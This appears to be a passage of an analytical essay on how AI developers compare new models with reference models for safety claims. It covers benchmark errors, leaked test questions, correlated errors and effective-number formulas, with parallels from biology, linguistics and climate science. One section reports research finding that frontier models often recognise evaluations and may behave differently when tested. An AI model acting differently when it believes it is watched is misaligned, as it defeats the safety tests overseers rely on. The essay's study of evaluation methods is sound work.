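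Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported a significant increase in mathematical ability on the corrected set. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a blog post by a digital agency and so a weaker source, says that scores rose across the board while the rankings stayed broadly the same. If so, the faulty version's rankings were roughly right, but its scores understated what all the models could do. The same model could have scored below a company's threshold of, say, 80 per cent on FrontierMath in May and above it in June.

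### Leaked questions

A model trained on a benchmark's questions can answer them from memory. OpenAI checked for this by having GPT-5 question three models about each problem in SWE-bench Verified, in exchanges of up to 15 turns. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced the original fix, or exact details of the problem's wording, for at least some problems. Using another company's model as the comparator doesn't avoid this contamination, because the benchmark comes from public code that many companies train on.

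Some leaks are much more extensive. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a base model from the Chinese company Baidu, answered a question from a school science quiz and then wrote out more questions from the test set, in their original order and with the correct answers. On a mathematics benchmark, it also reproduced the worked solutions.

A leak distorts a comparison most when only one model had access to the questions. In an invented example, a test has 100 questions, and 30 of them were in model R's training data. Each model gets all 30 leaked questions right.

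| Model | Share of unseen questions it solves | Leaked questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 50% | 30 | 65 |
| M, if its training data has the same leak | 60% | 30 | 72 |
| M, if the developer removed the leaked questions | 60% | 0 | 60 |

If M and R share the leak, both scores rise and M's lead shrinks from 10 points to 7. If only R has the leak because the developer cleaned M's data, M scores 5 points below R even though it is more capable. M would then pass a rule like the EU code's, under which it may not score higher than R. The developer was right to clean the data, but it now needs to test both models on questions that neither has seen.

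A leak may also fail to cancel out because models differ in how much they memorise. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reports on small models trained on data containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of a mathematics test. Their scores rose with the number of copies, and the larger ones gained more from the same number. If this holds for commercial models, which are vastly bigger, a leak would help a large reference model more than a small new one, so the small model would look weaker by comparison than it is.

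Related models can inherit memorised answers along with other flaws. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that deleting the exact questions from the training data is not enough, because paraphrases, discussions and synthetic data can still point to the answers. A developer can check for inherited answers in its own model family with the design used in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026). The researchers trained one teacher model on leaked answers, kept another teacher without them as a control, and trained student models on the teachers' outputs.

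If a test of dangerous knowledge leaks, a model looks more dangerous than it is, so a developer comparing its score with a fixed threshold errs on the side of caution. A leak has the opposite effect on a test of safe behaviour, where it makes the model look safer than it is.

Keeping benchmark questions private helps only if nobody has special access to them. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to a subset of its problems. This is a reason for caution when using the benchmark to compare OpenAI's models with a rival's, though it doesn't show that OpenAI trained on those problems.

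### Tests that models recognise

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) write in *EvalDetectBench* that frontier models can often tell when they are being evaluated. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that this ability grows with model size. If M recognises tests more often than R, their scores for safe behaviour are not comparable, even on identical questions.

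However, a model that recognises a test does not necessarily behave differently. The same summary cites a 2026 finding that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not their outputs mention being tested. But *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess whether one frontier model was misaligned, because the model's outputs mentioned being tested so often that the results seemed unreliable.

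### Whether ten benchmarks are ten measurements

A developer can try to reduce the effect of these faults by using many benchmarks, which helps more when the benchmarks measure different things. Researchers often study this with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that explains the most variation among models. If one combination explains nearly all of it, the benchmarks mostly measure the same thing.

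In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) found a dominant component in scores on 12 benchmarks of general ability. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) reported that the top three components together explained about 97 per cent of the variation in another set of benchmarks. Later analyses include Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), and Sha and Zhao's *BenchScope* (2026).

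| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks | Variation explained by one factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues, base models | 27 | 12 | 78.3% |
| Ren and colleagues, chat models | 26 | 12 | 70.8% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | From an index of 39 | About half |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Sha and Zhao | 4,576 | 6 | 75.6% |

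The percentages are not directly comparable, because the models, tests and statistical methods differ. But a single factor is the largest in every row.

Sha and Zhao convert such results into an effective number of measurements. If λᵢ is the share of the variation that component i explains, the effective number is

1 / (λ₁² + λ₂² + λ₃² + …)

Suppose one component explains 75 per cent of the variation in ten benchmarks, and the other nine explain equal shares of the rest. The effective number of components is 1 / (0.75² + 9 × 0.028²), or about 1.8. Sha and Zhao calculated 1.7 for the six benchmarks on Hugging Face's leaderboard. Model rankings on two of the six were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.96. Sha and Zhao treat the measure as a quick check for redundancy rather than a literal count of abilities.

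A developer that reports lower scores for M than for R on ten benchmarks may therefore have shown little more than that M has less general ability. This is still some evidence, because Ren and colleagues found that general ability correlated with scores on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, with correlations of 0.88 for biology, 0.81 for chemistry and 0.86 for cybersecurity. Their finding supports the kind of inference Google made when it relied on Gemini 3 Flash being less capable than Gemini 3 Pro.

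A correlation of 0.88 still leaves about 23 per cent of the variation in the models' rankings unexplained, and that remainder would include a model's unusual skill at one dangerous task. The hazardous-knowledge test is also another written quiz, so it cannot show whether general ability predicts how much hands-on help a model can give. A developer cannot infer much about a model's safeguards from its low general ability either. Ren and colleagues found that more capable models tended to resist jailbreaks somewhat less well, with correlations between −0.28 and −0.43.

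### Why the general factor is weaker among similar models

These studies mostly cover models ranging from weak to strong, whereas a developer usually compares a model M with a comparator R of similar ability. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. It cautions that models released years apart will rank in much the same order on almost any test, which raises the correlation.

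A simple statistical model shows how large this effect can be. If each score is the sum of general ability, with variance G, and a skill specific to that test, with variance S, the correlation between two tests is G / (G + S). If G is four times S across all models, the correlation is 0.8. Among models whose general ability has only a quarter of that standard deviation, G is a sixteenth as large and the correlation is 0.2.

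Sha and Zhao found an even sharper change. Scores on a mathematics test and a test of reasoning about stories had a correlation of 0.50 across all 4,576 models, but −0.64 in a selected group of 188, where models that did better on one test tended to do worse on the other. They attribute the reversal to model size, which raises both scores in the larger group. Krakauer found that one component explained 92 per cent of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64 per cent among four models released from September 2024 onward, which are too few to confirm a trend.

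General scores are therefore most useful when M is far behind R. If the two are close, the developer has to test the dangerous skill directly.

How much a company can infer from a model's general ability also depends on why the scores move together. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, models have a single underlying ability, and raising it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and rise together only because developers work on all of them. A company in a contingent world could make a model much better at hacking while leaving its general scores almost unchanged.

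Epoch AI found slight evidence for the contingent world in a small second component that it nicknamed "Claudiness". Anthropic's Claude models of the time were good at tasks such as operating a computer but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics, which Epoch AI thinks fits Anthropic's priorities. The component was only borderline significant, so it would be a mistake to base a safety claim on either account.

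### Correlated errors without shared ignorance

If two models fail the same questions, they may lack the same knowledge, perhaps because they share training data. But the way researchers run a test can produce the same pattern. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that models tended to get right or wrong together.

Ali first had single models answer a benchmark many times. A model's knowledge stays fixed between attempts, so it can't explain why the model would get certain questions right or wrong together on particular attempts. Ali detected no such groups of questions when each answer had its own random seed (the number that determines a model's random choices), but did detect them when all the questions in an attempt shared a seed or the same worked examples in the prompt.

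Ali then gave 500 multiple-choice questions to 24 models and found a strong pattern in the results that differences in overall skill did not explain. To find its cause, Ali moved each correct answer to a different letter. The pattern followed the letters rather than the questions, and its unusual strength depended on one model. Llama-3.2-1B chose "A" in 81 per cent of its replies to the original version, so it appeared able to answer the questions whose correct answer was "A".

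Ali next counted a question as correct only if a model got it right with the answer in all four positions. A model that guesses with a fixed preference for certain letters has at most a 1 in 256 chance of passing each question. Only a marginal pattern remained, involving two pairs of near-identical models and perhaps Llama-3.2-1B again. The models in each pair may share gaps in knowledge, but Ali did not test why they failed together.

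The same problem could affect studies that count how often two models choose the same wrong answer, as Kim and colleagues did. In an extreme case, two unrelated models that always guess "A" would agree on every question they both got wrong. This does not refute the evidence that models share errors. Ali mostly studied small models, and strong models may have weaker preferences for particular answer letters. But researchers should shuffle the answer options before they attribute such agreement to shared training.

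### When to share a benchmark

An evaluator needs to give M and R the same test to rank them. If M took an easy test and R a hard one, a higher score for M would mean little. Using the same test also removes some faults from the comparison, as the corrected FrontierMath set suggests.

To show that either model is safe, the developer needs different evidence, because another written quiz would probably also omit hands-on skill. A human uplift trial can measure that skill directly. Researchers randomly give some novices access to the model and others only ordinary resources, then compare how many in each group complete a harmless laboratory task that requires similar skills.

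Such trials are expensive because researchers need about 200 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an increase in success from 10 to 20 per cent. They also use harmless tasks, which only approximate a real attack. A company can therefore reasonably use quizzes for frequent checks and reserve trials for models that may be near a threshold.

Unpublished tasks from outside evaluators address leaks, because a developer can't train on questions it doesn't have. But unpublished questions can still contain errors, as FrontierMath's did. Outside evaluators should also decide which skills to test, because if they write questions to the developer's specification, they will omit the same skills the developer did.

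A trial of R does not establish that M is acceptable. Suppose the company in the biology example runs one and finds that R gives novices little practical help, which is good evidence that R is acceptable. If the company then uses the written quiz to extend this result to M, it still knows nothing about M's ability to interpret photographs of failed cultures. To find out, it would have to test that skill in M or include M in a trial.

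## How much evidence several related comparators provide

A developer that doubts its assessment of one reference model can compare M with several, hoping that a mistake about one will offset a mistake about another. This works only to the extent that the mistakes are independent.

### The effective number of comparators

Suppose each of n comparators gives the developer an estimate of M's risk. The error in each estimate has variance σ², and r is the average correlation between the errors of any two. If the developer averages the estimates, the variance of the result is

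σ² × [1 + (n − 1)r] / n

With m independent comparators, the variance would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of comparators, which is how many independent ones would be as informative as the related ones:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

*The Universe of Universes* (2026) gives the same formula for groups of language models that vote on an answer. With r = 0.6, six comparators count as 1.5 independent ones. As n grows, m approaches 1/r, so at this correlation the comparators can't count as more than 1.7 independent ones, however many there are.

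| Average correlation of errors | 2 comparators | 6 comparators | 20 comparators | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 20.0 | none |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

If the three companies' models are correlated at 0.78, the average in Spiro's forecasting study, they provide about as much evidence as 1.2 independent models. The true number is probably higher, because Spiro's measure overstates how many errors the models share.

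The formula assumes that all the estimates are equally reliable and that the developer averages them. Adding less reliable estimates can make the average worse. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3 per cent of questions right, while the best model got 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. The paper attributes the majority vote's poor result to these shared errors. Giving the weakest models an equal vote probably contributed too.

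*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that choosing the most accurate models is best if their errors are independent. It also gives an example in which the errors are not independent. A group with an average accuracy of 81 per cent misjudged a statement because almost all its GPT models made the same mistake, while a more varied group with an average of 72 per cent judged it correctly. This single example doesn't show how often that happens.

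### Measuring the correlation

An evaluator has to measure the correlation between the models' errors, not just between their answers. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) estimates that five models provided about 1.6 independent evaluations of whether software packages were relevant to cryptography. The estimate comes from the variance in the number of positive votes per package, which was about three times what independent voting would produce. But the number of positive votes also varies because some packages are relevant and others are not. This method would count five models that never made a mistake as a single evaluator, because they would always agree.

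*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by measuring errors against known answers. It reports that 15 small models making rough numerical estimates had an average error correlation of 0.83. A few questions with extreme answers inflated that figure, and more robust methods gave 0.64 to 0.67. By the formula above, the 15 models count as about 1.2 independent models at a correlation of 0.83 and about 1.5 at the more robust estimates.

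A safety claim depends on the correlation between errors in the models' risk assessments. Quiz questions measure the correlation between the models' own mistakes, so a figure based on them is only a stand-in. Two models may fail the same questions even though separate teams assessed their risks by different methods, which makes the assessments more independent than the quiz results suggest. Two very different models may also have gone through the same flawed assessment. Nobody can directly measure the correlation between assessment errors without knowing the models' true risks.

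### Why a close relative both helps and hurts

A comparator closely related to M is more likely to pose a similar risk, but the formula includes only the drawback of relatedness. To account for both effects, let D be the real difference between the comparator's risk and M's, and let A be the error in the comparator's assessment. A developer that uses the comparator's assessed risk as its estimate for M makes an error of D + A. If D and A are independent, their variances add.

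In an invented example, a sibling of M differs little from it, so D has a variance of 1, while A has a variance of 4. One sibling therefore gives a total of 5. With four siblings, suppose the differences have a correlation of 0.5 and the assessment errors one of 0.9. The variance of the average is

1 × (1 + 3 × 0.5) / 4 + 4 × (1 + 3 × 0.9) / 4 ≈ 4.3

An unrelated model differs more from M, so both parts have a variance of 4.

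| What the developer uses | From real differences | From assessment errors | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sibling | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Four siblings | 0.6 | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| One unrelated model | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Two unrelated models, assessed separately | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Four unrelated models, assessed separately | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Four unrelated models, with the siblings' correlation in assessment errors | 1 | 3.7 | 4.7 |
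| One sibling, assessed twice by independent methods | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The sibling is the best single comparator, but three more siblings barely improve the estimate. Even an unlimited number would leave a variance of 4.1, slightly higher than the variance from two unrelated models with separate assessments. Four unrelated models lose their advantage if their assessments have the same faults. For a developer with a limited budget, assessing one sibling again by an independent method improves the estimate more than adding three siblings.

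These figures depend on the invented variances and assume that M is equally likely to be more or less risky than a comparator. That assumption is probably wrong, because new models are usually more capable than old ones, so M may be riskier than all its comparators. If M's risk is 2 units higher than theirs on average, the estimate will be about 2 units too low, however many comparators the developer uses.

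### Species and independent contrasts

Biologists face the same problem when they study, for example, whether brain size increases with body size. Related species inherit both traits from a common ancestor, so they are not separate pieces of evidence. Felsenstein (1985), in *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method*, imagined eight species in four pairs of close relatives, which provide little more than four independent observations. In a worse case, 40 species in two groups of 20 provide about three independent observations, and a standard test shows a significant relationship that comes only from the difference between the two groups.

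Felsenstein's solution, independent contrasts, compares relatives with each other. Two sister species started from the same ancestor, so the difference between them reflects only what happened after they separated. If X₁ and X₂ are their values for a trait, and v₁ and v₂ measure how much change to expect along each branch of the family tree, the contrast is

(X₁ − X₂) / √(v₁ + v₂)

The biologist then replaces the pair with an estimate of their ancestor, giving more weight to the species on the shorter branch. Because this estimate is uncertain, the biologist lengthens the ancestor's branch by v₁v₂ / (v₁ + v₂). Repeating these steps down the tree turns n species into n − 1 independent contrasts.

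For AI, this method would check the premise that a model's risk rises with its test score. Suppose company A's two models score 60 and 62 on a biology quiz, and they raise novices' success rate in a harmless laboratory task by 20 and 18 percentage points. Company B's models score 40 and 42 and raise the success rate by 10 and 8 points. Across all four models, quiz scores and these increases correlate at 0.96. But within each company, the model with the higher score helps novices less. Company A would have little basis for using quiz scores to decide which of its two models is more dangerous.

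The method of independent contrasts requires a known family tree, the length of each branch, and traits that drift randomly up or down. AI models fit these requirements poorly because a model can have one parent that supplied its weights and another that generated its training data, and because developers push their models towards higher scores. Felsenstein also warned against inferring the tree from the same traits whose relationship is in question. An evaluator should likewise avoid inferring lineage from the answers used in the safety comparison.

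A simpler version uses only pairs of relatives whose common ancestor no other pair shares, such as a pair of seals and a pair of whales. It discards at least half the data. With five pairs of AI models, the higher-scoring model would help more in every pair about 3 per cent of the time if scores had no connection with the help given. Getting even this much evidence would still be expensive, because developers would have to run uplift trials on all ten models.

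### Languages and family effects

Linguists call the non-independence of related languages Galton's problem. Jäger (2026), in *Computational Typology*, re-examined a reported link between how many people speak a language and how many distinct sounds it has. Treating 1,182 languages as independent gave a correlation of 0.39. Jäger then split each value into a part shared by the language's family and a part specific to the language. The correlation was 0.58 between families but −0.07 within them, so the link did not hold among related languages.

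Another link that survived is that languages that add prefixes to words tend to have prepositions, while those that add suffixes tend to have postpositions, which follow the noun. With family effects alone, the correlation within families was very uncertain, with a plausible range from −0.67 to 0.98. Jäger then used a full family tree, which treats Spanish as closer to Portuguese than to Greek, and found a correlation of 0.35 between changes in the two features, with a range from 0.07 to 0.62.

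Applied to AI, the method would divide each model's assessed risk into a part common to its family and a part specific to the model. This requires running the same tests on several models from each of several families. A developer that uses only its own models has one family, so it cannot tell whether their assessments agree because the models are safe or because the assessments share a mistake.

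Family labels can also be misleading. *A Principled Framework for Evaluating on Typologically Diverse Languages* (Ploeger, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024) compared the grammar of 2,467 languages and found that a language's closest match belonged to another family in 32 per cent of cases. The evidence for AI is mixed. Kim and colleagues found more similar errors among models from the same company, but the study of 15 small models found no clear difference between pairs from the same family and other pairs.

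Languages also borrow features from their neighbours, and *Phylogenetic typology* (2021) acknowledges that models based on a family tree ignore such contact. Similarly, a model distilled from another company's model can acquire errors from outside its official family. Researchers can instead choose one language from each family, but Macklin-Cordes (2022), in *Challenges of sampling and how phylogenetic comparative methods help*, objects that this discards most of the data without ever achieving independence. The loss matters less in a safety comparison, because additional models from the same family provide so little information.

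### Climate models and weighting by genealogy

Climate models are a closer parallel, because they too are software that institutions adapt from one another. Knutti and colleagues' *Climate model genealogy* (2013) reports that most new models are strongly tied to their predecessors and that some share code and ideas with other models. Agreement between new models and their predecessors therefore provides only limited independent confirmation.

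*On the Number of Effective Climate Models* (Pennell and Reichler, 2010) compared 24 climate models with observations of 35 quantities, including rainfall and temperature. It estimated that the 24 models provided as much information as about 7.5 or 9 independent models, depending on the method. Adding another model would increase the information by 1 to 1.5 per cent, compared with 4.2 per cent if the models were independent.

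These estimates exclude the error pattern shared by all the models. When Pennell and Reichler included it, one of their methods gave an effective number of only three to four models. The lower figure is the better guide for a safety claim, because adding comparators cannot correct a mistake common to every assessment.

That method uses the same formula that Sha and Zhao applied to benchmarks. If every pair of errors has the same correlation r, it simplifies to

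n / (1 + (n − 1)r²)

Six comparators with r = 0.6 count as 2.1 independent ones by this formula, compared with 1.5 by the earlier one. This formula measures how varied the errors are, while the earlier one measures how precise an average is. A developer could choose the higher number unless it has to state which formula it uses. Annan (2017) complains more broadly that climate researchers often discuss independence without defining it rigorously.

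Researchers can give large families of related models less weight. *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity* (Kuma, Bender and Jönsson, 2022) traces the ancestry of 167 climate models and sorts them into 14 families. The published version, *Climate Model Code Genealogy* (2023), identifies 12 main families, so the grouping involves some judgement. Three families supplied about 70 per cent of the model runs in the most recent international comparison. Kuma and colleagues gave each family equal weight and divided it among the family's models. In a more detailed version, they passed the weight down the branches of the family tree.

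With the more detailed weighting, the average estimate of how much the Earth warms when carbon dioxide doubles rose by only 0.06 degrees between the last two comparisons, instead of 0.47 degrees. However, the gap between the two comparisons widened for some other quantities, and closer agreement does not prove that either average is right.

Kuma and colleagues also tried giving each institute equal weight. This increased the overall difference in climate feedbacks between the two comparisons, whereas weighting by ancestry reduced it by about 45 per cent. For AI, this suggests that grouping models by company is a poor substitute for tracing their lineage.

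Giving each family of models equal weight would reduce the influence of the best approach if many institutions copied it because it was good. It would also give a single poor model with no relatives as much influence as a large, well-tested family. *On constraining projections of future climate using observations and simulations* (2017) instead selects a subset of models with few components in common.

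To use these methods, AI developers would have to disclose each model's base model, teacher models and main sources of training data. Climate researchers can also check their models against decades of weather records, but AI developers have no such record for rare catastrophes and would have to estimate assessment errors from substitutes such as uplift trials.

### A procedure for a safety report

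A developer that supports a safety claim with several comparators could handle their relatedness in five steps.

1. Declare the lineage of M and every comparator, including base models and any models that produced training data. Do the same for the assessments by naming the tests, the graders and the people who made the final judgement. *The Universe of Universes* proposes scoring the overlap between two models' training data from 0 to 1, which would require detailed records from both developers.
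2. Group the comparators into families before looking at their assessed risks. Lineage should count for more than company names, and the report should say where lineage is unknown.
3. Calculate the result with each comparator weighted equally and with each family weighted equally, then repeat both calculations without each family in turn.
4. Add at least one comparator assessed by other means, such as an uplift trial run by outsiders instead of a written quiz.
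5. Widen the safety margin, the distance by which M's estimated risk must stay below the limit. The equivalence margin should not be widened, because that would make it easier for M to pass.

Suppose a company sets a limit of 12 on some scale of risk. It compares M with four of its own models, assessed at 9, 10, 10 and 11, and with one model each from companies B and C, assessed at 16 and 14.

| Comparators included | Average with equal weight for each model | Average with equal weight for each family |
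|---|---|---|
| All six | 11.7 | 13.3 |
| Without the company's own models | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| Without company B's model | 10.8 | 12.0 |
| Without company C's model | 11.2 | 13.0 |

With all six models weighted equally, M appears to be below the limit, but only because four of the six are the company's own. Weighting each family equally may also be wrong, since M's siblings may really be safer and more like M. The company can use the disagreement to decide what to investigate. An outside trial that confirms the low assessment of one sibling would strengthen its case much more than adding a fifth sibling assessed in the usual way.

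Correlated errors also make the average less certain than it looks. With six comparators and r = 0.6, the standard error is √(1 + 5 × 0.6) = 2 times what it would be if the errors were independent. If each estimate has a standard deviation of 3, the safety margin for 95 per cent confidence rises from 2.0 to 4.0. An average of 9 would therefore pass under a limit of 12 if the errors were independent, but not with this correlation.

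Developers and institutes already follow parts of this procedure. OpenAI disclosed o3's role in training gpt-oss and used SecureBio's tests alongside its own, Google has named the models on which it built some of its Flash models, and CAISI says it fixed its benchmark suite in advance. Researchers calculate effective numbers for language models, but they do so to combine the models' answers rather than to judge their risk. It is unclear whether any developer or institute follows the whole procedure.
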